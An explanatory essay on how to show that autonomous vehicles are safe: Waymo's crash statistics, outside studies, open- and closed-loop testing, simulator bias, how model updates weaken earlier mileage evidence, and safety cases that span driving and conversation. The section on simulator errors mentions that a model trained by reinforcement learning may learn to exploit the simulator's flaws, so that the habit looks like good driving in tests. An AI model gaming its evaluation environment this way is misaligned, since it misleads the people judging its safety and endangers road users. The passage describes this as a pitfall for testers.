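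The calculation also assumes that the system and the way it is used don't change, as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list). Miles driven on dry streets in Phoenix therefore can't be used to put an upper limit on the crash rate in snow. The human rate also changed, falling from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock note that treating it as uncertain would make the required distances even longer.

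Some of the evidence therefore has to come from cars that already carry passengers. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), releasing the cars early might make them as good as an average driver sooner and save more lives overall, but a crash caused by immature technology could turn the public against the industry.

### Waymo's record

The strongest evidence from real roads comes from Waymo, which reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance.

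| Crashes with | Expected of humans | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| An injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
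| An injury, involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals use Waymo's counts and treat the human figures as exact, so they cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes.

Waymo takes its crash figures for human drivers from police reports and traffic volumes for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, since an estimated 32% of them are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696 instead of 1,024, and the reduction would still be 74%.

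The serious-injury figure is more fragile. Waymo counts a crash in this row only if a police report confirms the severity, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report. Three more confirmed cases would double Waymo's count, although the reduction would still be about 90%.

The reduction also varies a lot with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers. That is a reduction of only 48%, and these crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with an expected 13, but that difference could be due to chance.

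Waymo researchers have published the comparison method in peer-reviewed papers, the latest covering 56.7 million miles. Reviewers have therefore examined the method, but not the current figures.

### What outsiders found and what they dispute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, allowed for unreported human crashes by removing the driverless crashes that a person would probably not have reported to the police, rather than by raising the human figures. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers judged only 22% of 736 crashes serious enough to count. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans.

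Waymo's figure is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, so the reduction has a statistical uncertainty range of 60% to 76%. Two methods with opposite corrections both found a large benefit, which is stronger evidence than either result alone. But results for individual cities differ widely. The institute found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash, so both figures may be right, but neither should be treated as a measure of overall safety in San Francisco. In Austin, the institute found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers. However, the trade magazine Collision Repair Mag puts the distance there at only about 555,000 miles, in which human drivers would average about two crashes.

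The institute's paper, *Rise of the machines* (2026), also separates rear-end crashes by which vehicle struck the other. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. That smaller reduction probably explains much of the weaker result for front-to-rear crashes in Waymo's own data.

Some critics, Infobae reports, say that comparing a new car full of sensors with an average fleet, including old cars and distracted drivers, mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. Much of this objection conflicts with Waymo's data. Waymo estimates that emergency braking halves the crashes in which a car hits the one ahead, which are about a quarter of all crashes, so braking alone would prevent about one crash in eight. Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re,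 in which injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for those from model years 2018 to 2021. How Waymo's cars compare with attentive, sober drivers remains unknown, because nobody records how many miles such people drive.

Philip Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that combined safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. The San Francisco power cut supports his point, since the waiting cars worsened congestion but hardly affected the crash rate. Counting every contact makes the opposite mistake of overstating the danger. Infobae mentions 797 crashes in six months of federal reports, which include any physical contact. Waymo calculates that neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour in 41% of its reported crashes, excluding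 those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

Deaths are still too rare to judge, as Waymo itself says. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), a report on an Arizona news site, describes one in September 2025, when a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell and was struck by another vehicle. Even if that were the only death in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would be 4.74 / 271.3 million, or about 1.75 per 100 million miles. That is above the 2013 national rate for human drivers, which also includes freeways and country roads.

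Waymo's comparison does not cover freeways or snow. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service in several cities to fix how its cars handle construction sites. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

Because Waymo uses specialised models, the example team can't borrow this record for a generalist agent and has to collect its own kilometres.

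### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

Teams do most of their testing on recordings and in simulation, because testing a new model only on the road would be too risky and too slow. In an open-loop test, the model receives recorded camera images and outputs a path, which the tester compares with what the human driver did. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car along the model's path, generates the camera images that would follow, and feeds them to the model, which outputs its next path.

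NVIDIA tested Alpamayo 2 Super in both open-loop and closed-loop settings. In the open-loop test, its best-of-six error was 0.911 metres over 6.4 seconds on 1,434 difficult recorded samples. According to an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page, the model scored 1.50 ± 0.13 in closed-loop tests on 913 reconstructed scenes in the company's AlpaSim simulator, and these tests revealed collisions and close encounters that the open-loop measures had missed.

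An open-loop test can miss a collision because it measures the size of an error but not its consequences. An average error of 0.9 metres is harmless if it puts the car slightly further along its lane, but it can be fatal if it puts the car closer to a cyclist. Errors also can't build up during the test, because every sample starts from the human driver's position. If the example car drifted 5 centimetres to the left every half second, a test that compares only the next half second would show an error of 5 centimetres, but after ten seconds of real driving the car would be a metre off course.

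Other road users in a recording don't react to the model being tested. NVIDIA gives the example of a model that changes lanes while the car in the next lane continues along its recorded path. The test may then show a crash that the other driver would have avoided, or miss one that the lane change would have caused later.

A closed-loop test of this size still provides little evidence about rare events. If a model drove through all 913 scenes without a collision, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3/913, or one collision in about 300 scenes. The example car's target is one in 12 million manoeuvres. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because difficult scenes are far more dangerous than average ones. To convert one into the other, the team would need to know how often each kind of scene occurs on real roads.

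### When the simulator is wrong

Simulation makes it practical to test over very long distances, and Waymo's cars cover tens of billions of miles this way. But simulating more miles reduces only the uncertainty due to chance, not the errors in the simulator itself.

Suppose the example car drives a billion simulated kilometres and has 500 collisions, or 0.5 per million kilometres. The 95% interval is narrow, from about 0.46 to 0.55, and the car seems to be well within its target. But suppose every one of these collisions happens when the car pulls out in front of someone who fails to brake. If simulated drivers fail to brake 10% of the time and real ones 20%, the real rate is 1 per million kilometres, twice the estimate. Simulating another billion kilometres would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

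The images can be wrong too. A simulator that reconstructs a street from a recording has pictures only from the recording car's route. The further the model departs from that route, the more the simulator has to fill in, and dangerous moments often involve the largest departures. A model trained by reinforcement learning may also learn to exploit the simulator's errors, for instance by relying on drivers who always give way. If the team then tests the model in the same simulator, that habit will look like good driving.

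To check the simulator, the team can run the same software on real roads and on simulated copies of those trips, then compare how often events common enough to count, such as hard braking, occur in each. If the simulator predicts 400 cases of hard braking and the real cars have 500, it underestimates them by a fifth. Raising the predicted collision rate by 25% to correct for this assumes that the simulator underestimates collisions by the same proportion, which nobody can verify without real collisions.

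Reconstructed crashes help assess the rarest outcomes. Waymo simulated its software in fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software avoids known human errors. But these crashes don't include situations that people handle easily and the software might not, so the result can't be used to estimate the software's overall death rate.

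### What an update does to the evidence

The rule of three bounds the accident rate for one version of the car. When the example team retrains the shared weights to improve conversation, the planner receives different internal states from the same camera images, so its planned paths can change unintentionally. The kilometres driven with the old weights are then evidence about a slightly different system.

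Combining data from the old and new versions can hide a much higher collision rate in the new one. Suppose the old version had 2 collisions in 9.5 million kilometres, and the new one has 2 in its first 500,000.

| | Distance | Collisions | Per million kilometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 9.5 million km | 2 | 0.21 |
| New version | 0.5 million km | 2 | 4 |
| Combined | 10 million km | 4 | 0.4 |

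The combined rate is well below the target, but the cars now on the road have had two collisions in 500,000 kilometres, which is four times the permitted rate. Two collisions are few, but a version that met the target would have two or more over that distance only about 9% of the time.

Waymo's published crash record also combines software releases. The company says that splitting it by release would leave too few miles for firm conclusions, and that recent miles dominate because the fleet has grown. It evaluates each new release separately before deployment and uses the crash record as a later check on that evaluation. This is reasonable, but the 82% reduction is an average over past releases, and the case for the newest one depends on Waymo's internal tests.

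Repeating the whole proof after every update is impractical for the example car. With 14 sets of weights a year, each needing 3 million collision-free kilometres, the team would have to drive 42 million kilometres a year. It also has to check again that the model's confidence is calibrated, because the temperatures fitted to the old weights may not suit the new ones.

### Keeping part of the old evidence

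The cleanest remedy is to freeze everything that affects driving. The action expert gets its input from the shared reasoner, so the team would have to freeze both and put the new conversational skills into additional weights that the car uses only for answers. It can then replay recorded images with the same random noise and check that the planned paths are identical to those from before the update. The kilometres driven before the update still count in full as long as the planner also gets the same computing time and text. The drawback is that the new training does not improve driving.

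If the shared weights have to change, regression tests can show how much the driving changed. The team runs both versions on the same recordings and looks for manoeuvres in which the paths differ by more than, say, 20 centimetres. Open-loop testing suits this purpose well because both versions get the same input and the team only needs to know whether they respond alike. If no path differs that much in 3 million manoeuvres, the rule of three limits such differences to one in a million. If at most one in 100 of them would cause a collision, the update adds at most one collision per 100 million manoeuvres, about 12% of what the target allows. In practice some paths will differ, and the team can examine those in closed-loop simulation instead of simulating millions of unchanged ones. Many smaller differences may still add up over a trip.

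Staged release limits the harm from whatever these tests miss. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars drives 200 kilometres per car per day, and the team installs the update in 20 of them first. In 25 days they cover 100,000 kilometres. If the new version has 30 collisions per million kilometres, the team can expect about three, compared with 90 if the whole fleet had used it for 15 days. But driving 100,000 kilometres without a collision would only show that the rate is below 30 per million, which is 30 times the target, so a small first stage mainly detects versions that are far too dangerous. The full fleet needs 15 days to cover 3 million kilometres, so with monthly updates each version would be in use for half the month before the team had enough evidence from that version.

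Statistical methods can carry over part of the earlier record. One approach, called a power prior, counts each old kilometre as a fraction w of a new one. If neither version has had a collision, the upper bound becomes approximately

3 / (n + w n₀),

where n is the distance driven by the new version and n₀ the distance driven by the old one. Here are the results for 1 million new kilometres and 20 million old ones.

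| Weight w of an old kilometre | Upper bound per million kilometres |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.14 |

With a weight w of 0.1, the new version meets the target after 1 million kilometres instead of 3 million. But the result depends mostly on w, which collision data can't determine when there have been no collisions. The team would have to justify the value of w from the regression tests and from common events such as hard braking, and agree on it before seeing the new results.

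It could instead estimate the probability that the update changed the driving at all. Suppose this probability is 10% after the regression tests, and that a changed version would have 3 collisions per million kilometres. That version would have only a 5% chance of driving a million kilometres without a collision, so doing so would reduce the 10% to about 0.6%. If the changed version had 1.5 collisions per million kilometres, the probability would fall only to 2.4%. Small deteriorations are therefore the hardest to rule out, even when they are large enough to miss the target.

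None of these remedies replaces the others. For an update to conversation, the team should prefer freezing where it can, because it gives the strongest argument. For an update to the shared weights, regression tests come first, because they justify counting kilometres driven before the update as evidence at all. Staged release is a safeguard during the period when that justification might still prove wrong.

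### Arguing safety for several domains at once

A safety case for the example car needs one claim about the whole vehicle, such as a limit on all collisions and injuries it causes per million kilometres. The team can divide that limit into shares:

- 0.7 for driving errors while nobody is talking to the car
- 0.1 for injuries caused by wrong advice
- 0.2 for harm that arises when the domains affect each other

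Adding the shares gives a valid upper limit even if the failures are related, as long as every way of causing harm falls under one of the shares. The team would run tests for the first two shares anyway, but someone has to design a test for the third.

Typical driving tests keep the passenger silent, while typical language tests ask the model about stored images and give it nothing to control. A model could pass both and still drive badly while it talks, because a long answer delays the next path or because the passenger's words become part of the input it plans from. Suppose the car has 0.5 collisions per million kilometres in silence and 15 during conversation, and passengers talk to it for 5% of the distance. The overall rate is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 15 = 1.2 per million kilometres. This exceeds the permitted rate of 1, but a driving test without conversation would measure only 0.5.

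Separate tests also miss contradictions between outputs. If the car says it is waiting for the cyclist while its path passes her with enough room, a grader who looks at either output alone may find nothing wrong. But the passenger may open the door, believing that the car is waiting.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten driving situations, eight kinds of conversation and six camera conditions make 480 combinations. To show that each has a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the team would need 3,000 runs of each without a failure, or 1.44 million runs in total. It could cover every pair of conditions with as few as 80 runs. That would be a quick way to find faults, but it wouldn't measure how often they occur, and it would skip most combinations of three, such as a question about the door, a cyclist approaching and glare on the camera.

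The team can reduce the number of combinations it has to test by removing interactions between domains from the design. If the planner has reserved computing time, a long answer to a passenger can't delay it. If the car treats a passenger's words as a request that the planner may refuse, fewer conversations can affect the path. The team then has to test that each barrier works, for example by running the most compute-intensive conversation it can construct during an emergency stop. The remaining combinations need closed-loop tests in which the simulated passenger talks, the camera image deteriorates and traffic reacts at the same time. The team has to repeat these joint tests after an update to any domain, even if the new version passes all of that domain's own tests.
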